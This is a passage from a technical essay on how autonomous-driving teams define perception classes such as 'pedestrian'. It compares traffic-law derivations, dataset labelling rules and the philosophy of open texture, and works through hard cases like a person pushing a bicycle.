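If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" both satisfy the condition in every state, the controller is safe with either. The paper describes these as initial ideas that need further development. Four years later, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still lists the lack of specifications for learned modules as a reason safety analysis is hard. It uses "perception contracts", which assign a set of acceptable outputs to each true state. Engineers can use a contract to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane, but they have to check on data whether the perception software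 satisfies the contract. A team without a mathematical model of its planning software can still ask informally whether the car would stay safe with either label.

### Deriving classes from traffic law

Mori and colleagues give a full derivation of object classes using the German road traffic regulations, the StVO. Their principle is that two objects need different classes if the car has different duties towards them. It may have to yield to a road user, for example, but not to a wild animal. They assume an ordinary light car without special rights and proceed as follows.

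1. They extract every duty from the text, with the objects it mentions. The rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at pedestrian crossings gives a duty towards pedestrians. It also gives an implicit duty to perceive the carriageway, since a car can't obey the rule otherwise.
2. They pass duties down from general categories to particular ones, using WordNet, a database of word meanings. A bus, for example, inherits all the duties that apply to vehicles.
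3. They merge categories that have exactly the same set of duties.
4. They arrange the sets in a tree, starting from the empty set, so that {A, B} goes below {A}.

A set sometimes fits in two places. In *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, a dissertation that returns to the method, Mori (2024) gives the example of {A, B, C}, which could go below {A, B} or {B, C}. The choice depends on the official catalogue of traffic penalties. If breaking rule C carries a heavier penalty than breaking rule A, the set goes below {B, C}.

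The law requires drivers to avoid collisions but does not rank collisions, so the second stage adds distinctions based on how severe and how likely a collision would be. It separates pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who have little protection, from other road users. It also separates objects likely to injure someone in a collision from those unlikely to. Mori and colleagues judge this roughly from an object's rigidity and size. Animals get their own categories because they may move erratically. A third stage adds names people can recognise, since a tree and a wall may involve the same duties but look very different.

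| Source of the distinction | Categories added | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Different legal duties | 39 | Bus; area where stopping is prohibited |
| Severity or likelihood of a collision | 6 | Vulnerable road users |
| Other names in the legal text | 55 | Tunnel |
| Names from driving datasets | 25 | Vegetation |

This makes 125 categories, 45 from law and safety and 80 from recognisability. (The 2023 paper's discussion gives 49 and 100, which doesn't match its own results, while the dissertation gives 45 and 80.) Only the 45 are based on a difference in duty or danger. In Mori's example, a model that confuses a taxi with a truck breaks no rule, because both belong to the legal category "vehicle". But 45 categories are too few for a complete system. The method leaves out individual traffic signs (one dataset distinguishes 313), changing states such as the colour of a traffic light, and relations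 between objects.

These categories are supported by argument but have not yet been tested. The dissertation gives "a tentative yes" to the question of whether one can systematically identify the categories needed for safe driving. Mori developed a way to test perception requirements by checking whether a change in the detected objects alters a network's predictions of human driving. He could not apply it to the categories, because no public dataset had the necessary labels and the network handled only a few classes. We also do not know how far the categories would change under another country's law.

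The method also does not answer the two engineers' question. It shows that the car has to recognise pedestrians, because the law creates a duty towards them, but it takes the word "pedestrian" from the legal text without defining it further. A team still has to decide whether the duty covers someone pushing a bicycle.

The list of classes also depends on the machine. Kroth and colleagues derive the scenes to record from what trucks and trams have to do in cities. Because trucks are tall, their scenes include bridges, underpasses and overhanging vegetation, which current perception datasets largely lack. A branch three metres above the road could be background for a passenger car, but a truck might have to stop for it.

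### Comparing two candidate classes

Once a team has candidate classes, it can compare them in pairs. For each pair, it asks whether the two classes differ enough in likely speed, ability to change direction, legal priority or severity of harm to change what the car does. One such difference is enough to keep the classes separate.

Among objects moving faster than 0.5 m/s in *nuScenes*, pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and bicycles 4 m/s. At those speeds, a cyclist who is 4 m from the lane and heading straight for it will reach it in one second, while a pedestrian will take about three.

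Suppose the car is 20 m from the person's path and travelling at 50 km/h. Assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 23 m to stop. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the path after 1.4 seconds. The pedestrian is then still about 2 m short of the lane, but the cyclist is already in it. The car could therefore keep its speed for the pedestrian but should have slowed down earlier for the cyclist.

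With a look-ahead time of two seconds, the class matters only between 2.6 m and 8 m from the lane. Within 2.6 m, both classes could enter the lane in two seconds, and beyond 8 m neither could. For a look-ahead time of t seconds, the range is 1.3t to 4t metres.

Average speeds are good enough to show how the test works, but a team shouldn't use them to set a safety margin, because some pedestrians run and many cyclists ride faster than 4 m/s. A cautious team would measure speeds in its own ODD and use one near the upper end for each class, which might shrink or widen the difference between the classes.

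Mori and colleagues deliberately leave speed out of their criteria. They accept that an object's class influences how it can move, but treat speed as a separate property that varies and can exceed the legal limit. This objection is fair where the car can measure current speed, but weaker for predicting the next two seconds. A waiting cyclist and a pedestrian standing beside them both have a measured speed of zero, but the cyclist could soon be moving much faster.

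The other criteria give mixed results for this pair. Pedestrians can change speed and direction abruptly, which makes them hard to predict, while a moving cyclist needs more room to turn. The rule about pedestrian crossings gives the two different legal priority. Severity is similar for both, since neither has a car body for protection.

A person pushing a bicycle at walking pace is also 4 m from the lane. To reach it within two seconds, they would have to get on and ride. The ride takes one second at 4 m/s, which leaves one second to mount and pick up speed. If recordings show that people nearly always take longer, the system can treat the person as a pedestrian at this distance, as far as speed is concerned. A longer look-ahead time could change the answer because it leaves more time to mount. To settle the question of priority, the team needs a lawyer to say whether the crossing rule applies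 to someone pushing a bicycle.

Teams should test each pair in both directions, because one mistake can be much worse than its reverse. Treating a pedestrian as a cyclist causes some unnecessary braking, but the reverse can cause a collision. Similarly, Mori and colleagues note that mistaking a child for a dog may be more serious than the opposite error. They looked for categories a system could choose as the cautious option when in doubt, and found only two in the whole legal structure. Most confusions between legal categories lead the system directly to break a rule.

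### Class, attribute or merged class

When a difference only sometimes affects what the car does, the team may not need a separate class for it. They can instead record the difference as an attribute, which adds information to a class, as in "pedestrian, with bicycle". Or they can drop the distinction and give both groups one broader label.

"Child" works better as an attribute of the class "pedestrian" than as a separate class. Mori and colleagues expect children to move erratically, so the car may need to leave them more room, but it should otherwise treat them like other pedestrians. If the model misses the attribute, the planning software still receives "pedestrian". If "adult" and "child" are separate classes, the model might give each a probability of 0.45 and give "signpost" the remaining 0.10. Neither "adult" nor "child" would then pass a threshold of 0.5, although the model assigns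 a total probability of 0.90 to the object being a person.

Wheelchair users are harder to classify. An attribute is enough if they move at about walking speed and have the same priority as people on foot, but a powered wheelchair may be faster. *BadODD* (2024), a dataset of roads in Bangladesh, makes "wheelchair" a separate class and describes it as a two-wheeler with priority. It defines most of its vehicle classes by number of wheels, source of power and size, because a list of local names would grow with every new type of vehicle. But wheels and size are only a rough guide to how the car should respond, so a team would still have to run the pair test.

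Splitting classes too finely leaves fewer examples of each. On *nuScenes*, an early laser-based detector scored 59.7 out of 100 for pedestrians but only 1.1 for bicycles, one of the rarest classes. Rarity was only part of the cause, since the bicycle score rose to 30 when the evaluation counted only objects on roads and pavements. Bicycles elsewhere are often parked and partly hidden. More classes also mean more boundaries on which people can disagree. With k classes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 classes make 45 pairs and 125 make 7,750. Labellers need guidance on every pair that people confuse, though not on pairs as distinct as a tunnel and a bus.

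Merging classes removes some of these disagreements. If the two engineers differ only over whether 3% of objects are pedestrians or cyclists, putting both in a single class reduces the disputed share to zero. But the planning software then has to use one range of speeds for both. If that range includes cycling speeds, the car slows down for anyone within 8 m of the lane who might enter it, including all the pedestrians on an ordinary pavement, but if it covers only walking speeds, the car will react too late to cyclists.

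The *nuScenes* labellers used 23 classes, but the dataset's detection task uses only 10. The task merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and drops classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so it has no class for wheelchairs, pushchairs or ambulances. This is a reasonable way to get enough examples for a research benchmark, but the number of annotations doesn't determine which distinctions a car needs to make. For example, a police officer directing traffic can overrule a traffic light, and missing a rare object can be dangerous.

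Users of *nuScenes* can undo these choices because the original labels still exist. If the labellers had written only "pedestrian", somebody would have to look at the pictures again to find the police officers. So if labellers can reliably see a difference that might affect the car's action, it is safer to record it as an attribute and merge later. Every extra attribute takes labelling time, which is a reason to run the pair test first. A remainder class offers some protection against what the team didn't foresee. *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 classes, has two, "Others" and "Other-Pedestrian". Such classes keep unusual objects in the data for later sorting, but until then the label gives the planning software no basis for choosing a response to them.

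### Partial specifications

A team may decide to have a pedestrian class but be unable to define it completely. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki recommend writing down what the team can state, and call the result a partial specification. It rules out some outputs for an input but may leave several, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one.

For a class, it can consist of two kinds of condition:

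- **Necessary condition:** everything in the class meets it. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. Many other things are also shorter than that, so meeting the condition doesn't make something a pedestrian.
- **Sufficient condition:** anything that meets it is in the class. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. A person in a wheelchair doesn't meet it but may still be a pedestrian.

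Other statements can constrain the output without describing a pedestrian. The answer should stay the same if the person appears further left in the picture or if snow is falling. Context can help too, since a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

During development, engineers can use these statements to check labels and to create extra training pictures by adding snow to existing ones. In operation, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests using a height limit of 9 feet to filter out false detections. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a simple, cautious fallback rule. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the rule treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The rule would be unrealistic if applied to every object, but it is usable when the detector is only occasionally unsure.

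They also suggest asking whether a broader requirement would be enough. If the car only has to avoid hitting pedestrians, detecting every obstacle may be enough. They consider this easier to specify, although defining "obstacle" has its own problems. If the car cannot avoid hitting one of two objects, it does need to know which of them is a person.

Partial specifications depend on terms that sensors can check. Height works fairly well because a laser scanner can measure it, but "leg" and "torso" need definitions of their own. Even a measurable condition can have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that theirs hold with high likelihood. For example, a tall adult carrying a child on their shoulders can exceed 8 feet. If the detector draws one box around both, a strict height filter would remove both people from the car's detections.

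A partial specification that both engineers accept can't settle their dispute either. Let A and B now be the sets of objects that count as pedestrians under the two readings. Every disputed object is in exactly one of these sets.

1. A necessary condition that is true under both readings holds for everything in A and everything in B, so every disputed object meets it.
2. A sufficient condition that is true under both readings holds only for objects that are in both A and B, so no disputed object meets it.

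The conditions therefore neither exclude nor include any of the disputed objects. In the example where 3% of objects are disputed, they still help catch errors on the other 97%. A condition that separated the disputed objects, such as "a pedestrian is not travelling with a bicycle", would be false under one of the readings, so the company would be choosing reading B by adding it to the specification.

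## Comparing existing definitions of a pedestrian

Engineers who have to decide what to call a person pushing a bicycle can start with the labelling rules that many research groups have published for street scenes. *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases* (2024), an article from the labelling company Segments.ai, lists several public datasets with published guidelines, but cautions that simply copying them is often not straightforward. Comparing them is easier, and shows which cases the team's own definition will have to settle because the guidelines differ or none of them covers the case.

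The comparison needs no recordings and should take days rather than months. Finding the same gaps later means far more work. In *InfraParis*, Franchi, Hariat and colleagues (2023) report about 1.5 hours of labelling and 20 minutes of checking for each of 7,301 images, or roughly 13,400 hours in all. If the class rules had turned out not to fit the task, someone would have had to go through those images again.

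### Seven cases in five datasets

To compare how datasets define a pedestrian, the team has to look up each case in the definitions or labelling instructions, because class names alone are not enough. For example, Waymo lists "Pedestrian", "Bicyclist" and "Bicycle" among the classes in its open driving dataset, but these names don't show which class someone walking beside a bicycle belongs to.

This section compares how five datasets define a pedestrian. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) defines 30 classes for labelling every pixel of a street picture. *InfraParis* applies a similar scheme to colour and infrared pictures from the Paris area. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade et al., 2019) labels individual points in laser scans recorded around Karlsruhe. *nuScenes* marks objects with boxes, using both camera and laser data, and *Mixed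 Signals* (2025) does so in combined laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit.

| Case | Cityscapes | InfraParis | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | Mixed Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Person | Person | Probably bicyclist | No separate class | Not stated |
| Wheelchair user | Rider | Rider | Not stated | Pedestrian: wheelchair | Not stated |
| Standing e-scooter rider | Rider | Rider | Not stated | Pedestrian: personal mobility | Rules conflict |
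| Child in a pushchair | Rules conflict | Rules conflict | Not stated | Pedestrian: stroller | In one pedestrian box with the adult |
| Seated person | Person | Person | Person | Pedestrian, with an attribute for posture | Not stated |
| Mannequin | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Pedestrian: adult | Not stated |
| Reflection | Not stated | Not stated | Outlier, for false laser points | No separate class | Not labelled |

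"Not stated" means the class rules don't mention the case, although a labeller might work out an answer from them. The nuScenes column is based on class and attribute names, except for mannequins, where it is based on the instructions given to labellers.

### Legs, distance and the bicycle

Cordts and colleagues define a person as a human who would rely mainly on their legs to move. They include people pushing a bicycle and people standing next to one with both legs on the same side of it. Someone stopped at a traffic light with one leg on each side of the bicycle is therefore a rider. Franchi and colleagues use the same rules. In a clear picture, a labeller can usually see where someone's legs are and doesn't have to guess what the person will do next.

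Behley and colleagues use distance instead. Their "bicyclist" class covers people riding a bicycle or "standing in close range to a bicycle (within arm reach)". Someone waiting at a crossing beside a stranger's parked bicycle is therefore a bicyclist in SemanticKITTI but a person in Cityscapes. Someone pushing a bicycle is also within arm's reach of it, but is walking rather than standing, so they could belong to the "person" class, which covers "humans moving by their own legs". The arm's-reach rule probably takes priority because it is more specific, but the wording allows either label.

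Behley and colleagues generally followed the class definitions of Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, another street dataset, and adjusted them for laser data. They dropped the separate class for riders and gave the rider and the bicycle one label, because a single scan has too few points to tell them apart. Combining several scans makes a stationary object clearer, but their riders were always moving. They give no reason for extending that label to people standing nearby. The same lack of detail may explain it, because the points from a person leaning on a bicycle are hard to separate from the bicycle's.

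Each of the two engineers from the beginning can now cite a published dataset. The one who says "cyclist" can cite SemanticKITTI, but its stated reason for merging the rider and the bicycle is the density of laser points, which is unrelated to how the person will move. That reason is weak for a car whose cameras can separate the two, and irrelevant to planning software that predicts cycling speed for anything labelled a cyclist.

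Cordts and colleagues define a rider as someone relying on a device for movement, which can conflict with the leg rule. Cyclists often stand on one pedal and coast for the last few metres before they get off. Both legs are then on the same side of the bicycle, which suggests "person", but the bicycle is still carrying them, so they also fit the definition of a rider. A team can find this conflict just by reading the two definitions together.

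The datasets also differ on where to draw a person's outline. InfraParis includes a backpack in the person's label but excludes things that touch the ground, such as a trolley. Under that rule, a pushed bicycle would need a separate label. SemanticKITTI labels the bicycle and the person together as "bicyclist". A model trained on SemanticKITTI would therefore learn to detect a longer object, and software that estimates how soon something will reach the lane may measure from the front wheel instead of the person's body.

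### Wheelchairs, scooters and pushchairs

The definitions in the table conflict most sharply over wheelchair users. Cityscapes and InfraParis put them in the "rider" class, along with people on motorcycles, skateboards and horses, and people in open-top cars. In nuScenes, "wheelchair" is a subclass of "pedestrian".

"Rider" makes sense as a description of how someone is moving, but it is of little use to planning software because the class includes people travelling at anything from walking pace to the speed of a motorcycle. Under the pair test from the previous section, wheelchair users and motorcyclists would almost certainly need separate classes.

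Two of the datasets each have conflicting rules for a child in a pushchair. Cordts and colleagues include babies in the "person" class, but they define a rider as someone who relies on a device for movement, which also describes a baby in a pushchair. The pushchair itself belongs to "dynamic", a class for movable objects that fit nowhere else. InfraParis has the same conflict, since "person" includes toddlers while "rider" covers anyone using a device to travel. Under one guideline from this family, labellers distinguish the two classes by imagining the human moving one metre and asking whether they would walk. Most babies would fail this test for "person", even outside a pushchair.

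*Mixed Signals* clearly instructed its labellers to draw a single box around a pedestrian and a pushchair. This saves work and may suit laser data, but the labels then don't record the child as a separate road user. The rule also doesn't cover a pushchair that the adult lets go of, which might then roll into the road. *nuScenes* has a separate "stroller" class, so its users can at least find these cases.

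### Seated people, mannequins and reflections

Four of the datasets treat a seated person as a person or pedestrian. Franchi and colleagues list people sitting on the ground, on benches and on chairs. *nuScenes* records posture as an attribute. A data card for it, *NuScenes Dataset*, gives 13,939 pedestrian boxes marked as sitting or lying down, about 6% of those with a recorded posture. The published definition in *Mixed Signals* covers "individuals traveling on foot", including people walking or running, which, read literally, excludes someone sitting on a bench. But labellers probably marked such people as pedestrians, because no other class fits them.

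Labellers for nuScenes were instructed to mark mannequins as adult pedestrians, while the class rules of the other four datasets don't mention them. Most people would agree that a mannequin isn't human, so the missing rule in those four may not indicate conceptual uncertainty. The difficulty is usually in seeing the difference, which a closer view would resolve. But a team still has to decide what the car should do about a human-shaped object that its detector can't distinguish from a person. Cityscapes would provide few examples from shop windows, because its labellers marked glass buildings as "building" and treated anything visible through a hole in an object as part of that object. They would probably have labelled both a mannequin behind the glass and a customer standing next to it as part of the building.

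"Reflection" can refer to two different things. In laser scans, reflections can cause false points, for which Behley and colleagues have an "outlier" class. In camera images, a shop window can show a convincing image of a pedestrian who is actually behind the car. Labellers for *Mixed Signals* were told not to label reflections, and because they worked on laser scans, this presumably refers to false points. A team that copied the rule into a camera guideline might be applying it to a case it was not meant to cover.

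A missing rule can also hide disagreement during labelling. Franchi and colleagues told labellers to mark uncertain cases "unlabeled", so that wrong labels would not harm training. They illustrate 14 ambiguous objects, including a crane, stone balls and flower pots, but none of them are people. SemanticKITTI has fallback classes for unclear cases, and one person checked all the labels and corrected inconsistencies. These are sensible ways to finish a dataset, but they leave little record of the cases that labellers found difficult, which another team would most like to know about.

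### The rare pedestrians of nuScenes

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets, which means many models have learned from its classes. Its detection task leaves out wheelchairs and pushchairs. Rarity is the stated reason for dropping classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, and readers can use the counts in the data card to check how far it explains these two omissions.

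| Subclass of pedestrian | Boxes | Treatment in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Dropped |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Dropped |
| Personal mobility | 395 | Dropped |

The data card is a secondary source, but Scale AI, the company that labelled the data, gives the same figures for adults, cars and barriers. (Its figure for traffic cones is identical to its figure for adults, which looks like a copying error.)

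The three dropped subclasses are all rare, but police officers are rarer than pushchairs and stayed in the task because its designers merged them with adults. Merging would also have solved the shortage of examples for the other three, which together have only 1,970 boxes and would have enlarged the pedestrian class by 0.9%. The designers must therefore have judged that police officers are similar enough to other pedestrians and that wheelchair users are not. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that also scores the size and speed of each box, but it is a judgement about what counts as a pedestrian and doesn't follow from the number of annotations.

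The task has no correct answer for a wheelchair user, so a detector that misses every one loses no points. A team that trains on the merged labels also risks teaching its model that wheelchair users are background. The team can restore them from the original labels, but the 503 wheelchair boxes include repeated views of the same people and could come from as few as 13 appearances. The labellers marked each 20-second scene twice per second, so one person in view throughout would account for about 40 boxes. Children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility vehicles are extremely rare in other driving datasets too, so adding another public dataset may not help much.

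### Two sets of rules for one dataset

The definitions that a dataset's users read may differ from the instructions its labellers had. *Mixed Signals* includes both, and they conflict on several vehicles that people ride:

- **Electric bicycles** belong to "bicycle" in the published definitions but to "motorcycle/motorized bike" in the labellers' instructions.
- **Mopeds** belong to "motorcycle/motorized bike" in the published definitions but to "portable personal mobility vehicle" in the instructions.
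- **Electric scooters** belong to "portable personal mobility vehicle" in the published definitions. The instructions have "scooters" under "motorcycle/motorized bike", without specifying which kind.

The labels probably follow the instructions, because the labellers worked from them. Someone who relied on the published definitions could therefore train a model on mopeds while believing the examples were electric scooters. Some of these conflicts may disappear in the benchmark, which uses only the classes vehicle, bike and pedestrian.

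The instructions also contradict themselves. One rule is to leave unclear objects unlabelled, while another is to put them in an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. The form's table for edge cases is empty apart from the word "Extreme". The two recorded questions concern how to display the laser points and what to do when the sensors are out of sync. The dataset's makers describe rigorous quality control, so it would be unfair to conclude that the labels are poor. But a team that adopts these instructions would have to write its own rules for most of the cases in the first table.

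### Translating one dataset's labels into another's

Teams often want to train on several datasets together. The simplest method is a lookup table that replaces every label in one dataset with a label from the other. This works only if each class in the first dataset fits entirely inside one class of the second. If f(x) is the first dataset's label for an object x and g(x) is the second's, a lookup table exists only when

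f(x) = f(y) implies g(x) = g(y)

for every pair of objects x and y. Cityscapes and SemanticKITTI fail this condition in both directions, if the arm's-reach rule covers people who are pushing bicycles.

| Object | Cityscapes | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking, no bicycle nearby | Person | Person |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Person | Bicyclist |
| Person riding a bicycle | Rider | Bicyclist |

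In a conversion from Cityscapes to SemanticKITTI, "person" would have to stay "person" in the first row but become "bicyclist" in the second. In the other direction, "bicyclist" would have to become either "person" or "rider". No translation table can do this, because the labels don't distinguish between these cases. If the team translates SemanticKITTI's "person" to "person" and "bicyclist" to "rider" anyway, the combined data will label some people pushing bicycles "person" and others "rider". The model will then learn the label used by whichever dataset contributes more of these examples, as it did with the two label suppliers earlier.

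The team can avoid the conflict by merging all three rows into one class, but then it loses the difference between walking and cycling. Otherwise, someone has to recheck the disputed objects. In Cityscapes, they could check only people whose outlines touch a bicycle, since a bicycle without a rider has its own label. In SemanticKITTI, the bicycle is part of the "bicyclist" label, so every bicyclist needs checking. The dataset marks whether a bicyclist moved while in view, which would help to find bystanders but not people pushing bicycles.

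Detailed labels are much easier to combine. With the original *nuScenes* classes, a team can relabel "wheelchair" as "rider" to match Cityscapes, or as "pedestrian" if its own definition requires that.

Matching definitions don't make two datasets interchangeable, however. Franchi and colleagues aligned the classes in InfraParis with those in Cityscapes so that models could transfer between the two datasets, then tested the transfer. They scored models by mean intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the prediction and the label by the total area the two cover for each class, then averages the results over classes. Their largest model scored 70.6% on InfraParis pictures after training on InfraParis, but 63.0% after training on Cityscapes. On Cityscapes pictures, it scored 81.0% after training on Cityscapes and 63.9% after training on InfraParis.

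The rules for "person" and "rider" are almost the same in both datasets, so they can hardly explain losses of 7.6 and 17.1 points. The datasets also differ in their cities, cameras and a few other classes (caravans count as cars in InfraParis, for example). A drop in accuracy between datasets is therefore a poor measure of how much their definitions conflict. To measure the effect of definitions, a team would have to keep the images the same and change only the labels.

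### How much weight to give a conflict

When two datasets treat a case differently, competent people have interpreted the concept in different ways, so a team can't expect its labellers to agree without a rule. Neither dataset is necessarily wrong, because a rule that suits sparse laser points may not suit camera images, and a research benchmark can leave out wheelchair users, whom a car on a public road must recognise. Comparing datasets also doesn't show how common the disputed cases are, so the team still has to estimate how often they occur from recordings in its own ODD.

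Agreement between datasets can be weak evidence for a definition. Cityscapes and InfraParis both class wheelchair users as riders, but InfraParis adopted the Cityscapes scheme, so counting both would count one decision twice. The reason for a rule, where the paper gives one, is more useful because a team can check whether it applies to its own car. SemanticKITTI, for instance, merges riders and bicycles because its laser scans are sparse, which is relevant only if the team's car also relies on sparse laser scans.

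The comparison should also include traffic law, with a column for each jurisdiction in the ODD, because dataset definitions only determine how road users are labelled, while the law determines who has to give way. Suppose the law gives wheelchair users the same priority at a crossing as people on foot. A car trained on Cityscapes labels would report them as riders, and if its planning software treated riders as cyclists, it might not stop for them. Because the car has to obey the law, the team can keep the Cityscapes label only if it adds an attribute for wheelchair users that makes the planning software give way.

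## Writing a definition and testing it on hard cases

After comparing published definitions, a team still has to write its own. It can start from an existing draft, such as Czarnecki and Salay's "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". That draft leaves four of the five hard cases tested below undecided for different reasons, so a change that resolves one case may not help with another.

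### How definitions fail

Ecologists have a similar difficulty with words such as "endangered", which laws and budgets depend on. In *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002) noted that earlier classifications in their field mostly dealt with uncertainty about facts, and added a category for uncertainty in language. It covers ambiguity, vagueness, underspecificity, context dependence and the indeterminacy of theoretical terms. A term is indeterminate when its past use doesn't completely fix its future use, which is close to what philosophers call open texture.

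| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: a word has two senses | "Road" can mean the carriageway alone or the whole width between the buildings, including the pavements | Choose one sense |
| Vagueness: there is no sharp edge | A cyclist who falls off turns into a person on the ground over several frames | Draw a line by convention |
| Underspecificity: there is too little detail | "Vehicle occupant" doesn't specify whether a wheelchair counts as a vehicle | Add the detail |
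| Context dependence: the meaning shifts with the setting | "Near the road" covers a longer distance beside a fast road than in a 30 km/h street | State the setting or give a measurement |
| Open texture: nobody foresaw the case | Someone wears motorised shoes that double their walking speed | Decide when the case turns up |

A team can often identify the failure by asking people who disagree to put the definition in their own words. If one says "carriageway" and the other says "everything from wall to wall", the word is ambiguous.

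With the falling cyclist, the paraphrases would match. Everyone would also agree on how to label the rider a second before the fall and the person on the ground a second after it. They would differ only over the frames in between. A rule such as "until the cyclist loses control" doesn't settle those frames, because the moment of losing control is also unclear. A visible event, such as the body coming clear of the saddle and pedals, narrows the disagreement to a frame or two. The choice of event is partly arbitrary, but labellers can apply the rule consistently.

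### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in 1945, in an argument against the view that a statement means whatever would conclusively verify it. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because nobody has needed to decide. As Margalit summarises the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how to apply such a term in every possible situation, since we can't envisage them all. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's conclusion that "there will always remain a margin of uncertainty".

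On this account, more exact rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* disputes that description and criticises Waismann for apparently thinking that only definitions draw boundaries. If the criticism is right, a file of decided examples could draw part of a boundary that the written rules don't cover.

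The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated open texture with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that the people who wrote such a rule had not considered whether the peace of the park should give way to children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to choose between those aims, and can't avoid the choice by studying the word "vehicle" more closely. The two engineers have the same problem with "pedestrian" until someone tells them what the class is for.

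Bicycles and toy cars, though, are much easier to foresee than a gigantic cat. Whoever wrote the park rule could have listed most of Hart's doubtful cases in an afternoon. A team shouldn't blame open texture for gaps in its definition that it could have found by listing likely cases.

### Searching for boundary cases

One way to look for hard cases is to start with an undisputed pedestrian, such as an adult walking in a traffic lane, and change one property at a time.

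| Property | Start | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Walking | Running, crouching, sitting, lying |
| Conveyance | None | Pushed bicycle, wheelchair, pushchair, skateboard, horse |
| Contact with a vehicle | None | Leaning on it, sitting on the bonnet, standing on a step outside, inside |
| Place | Traffic lane | Kerb, pavement, car park, footbridge above the road |
| Alive | Living | Dead, never alive (a mannequin) |
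| Whole | Whole body in the open | Part of it in the open, such as a leg out of a car door; only a picture |

If property i has aᵢ alternatives, there are Σaᵢ single changes and Σaᵢaⱼ combinations of two, counting each pair of properties once. With 4, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2 alternatives, there are 21 single changes and 180 pairs. At a minute each, these 201 cases take less than half a day, and many pairs can be discarded immediately because they are impossible, such as a running mannequin. Testing every combination of all six properties would require 6,750 cases.

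Pairs of changes are worth testing because two changes that are harmless separately can make a difficult case together. Someone running is plainly a pedestrian, and there are good reasons to treat someone walking with a bicycle as one too. But someone running beside a bicycle may be about to jump on, so the argument that people with bicycles take a long time to mount doesn't apply.

Safety engineers already search for hazards this way, using guide words that prompt them to vary each property of a process. The CV-HAZOP checklist applies the method to computer vision, from the light source to the camera and the algorithm. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and used them to choose realistic ways of degrading a picture, such as blur and frost. They were looking for conditions that might confuse a detector, whereas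 boundary cases are objects whose class is in doubt even in a perfect picture.

The search can only find cases that the listed properties can express. Motorised shoes would have escaped this one, because nobody listed footwear.

### Five cases for the draft definition

If "road" means the carriageway, someone about to step off the kerb is not yet a pedestrian. Suppose they are half a metre from the lane and walking at 1.3 m/s. They will enter it in about 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5 m. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, the car needs 23 m to stop, so the class would start to apply too late to be useful. If "road" includes the pavement, the person is already a pedestrian.

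**A wheelchair user.** The draft excludes them if a wheelchair is a vehicle and includes them if it isn't.

**A worker on the back of a refuse lorry** stands on a step outside the vehicle, so "occupant" fits badly, and "rider" usually suggests a bicycle or a horse. If labellers call the worker a pedestrian, the training data will contain pedestrians travelling at the speed of a lorry. If they don't, the worker's label has to change as soon as the worker steps down into the traffic.

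The draft has no rule for when a cyclist who falls off stops being labelled "cyclist". That label was the more cautious one for someone approaching the lane from the side, because it made the car slow down earlier. It is the more dangerous one when the car is following a cyclist who falls. If the software keeps predicting a speed of 4 m/s for two seconds after the fall, its predicted position will be up to 8 m beyond where the cyclist is lying.

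The draft includes **a person lying in the lane**, since they are in the road and are neither an occupant nor a rider. The planning software still needs a record that they are lying down, because they won't move out of the way, but an attribute can provide it.

### Three revisions

An obvious repair is to settle what "road" means and exempt wheelchairs. A person walks 2.6 m in two seconds, so a team might round that up and write:

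> **Revision 1.** A pedestrian is a person on the carriageway, or within 3 m of its edge, who is not travelling in or on a vehicle. A wheelchair is not a vehicle.

This includes the person at the kerb, the wheelchair user and the person pushing a bicycle, but it now excludes a child who is 4 m from the carriageway and running towards it. Labellers have to judge 3 m from a picture, and someone walking at about that distance will enter and leave the class from one frame to the next. It is still unclear whether the worker on the lorry is "travelling" while the lorry stops for a bin. The revision also introduces an error. The draft excluded all riders, but a horse is not a vehicle, so a person on horseback now counts as a pedestrian. A team that retested only the cases it was trying to repair would miss this.

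The trouble with distance comes from putting it in the definition at all. The perception system measures where a person is, so the planning software can use the position separately. The worker on the lorry suggests replacing "travelling" with something a labeller can see:

> **Revision 2.** A pedestrian is a person whose weight is not resting on a vehicle or an animal. A wheelchair is not a vehicle.

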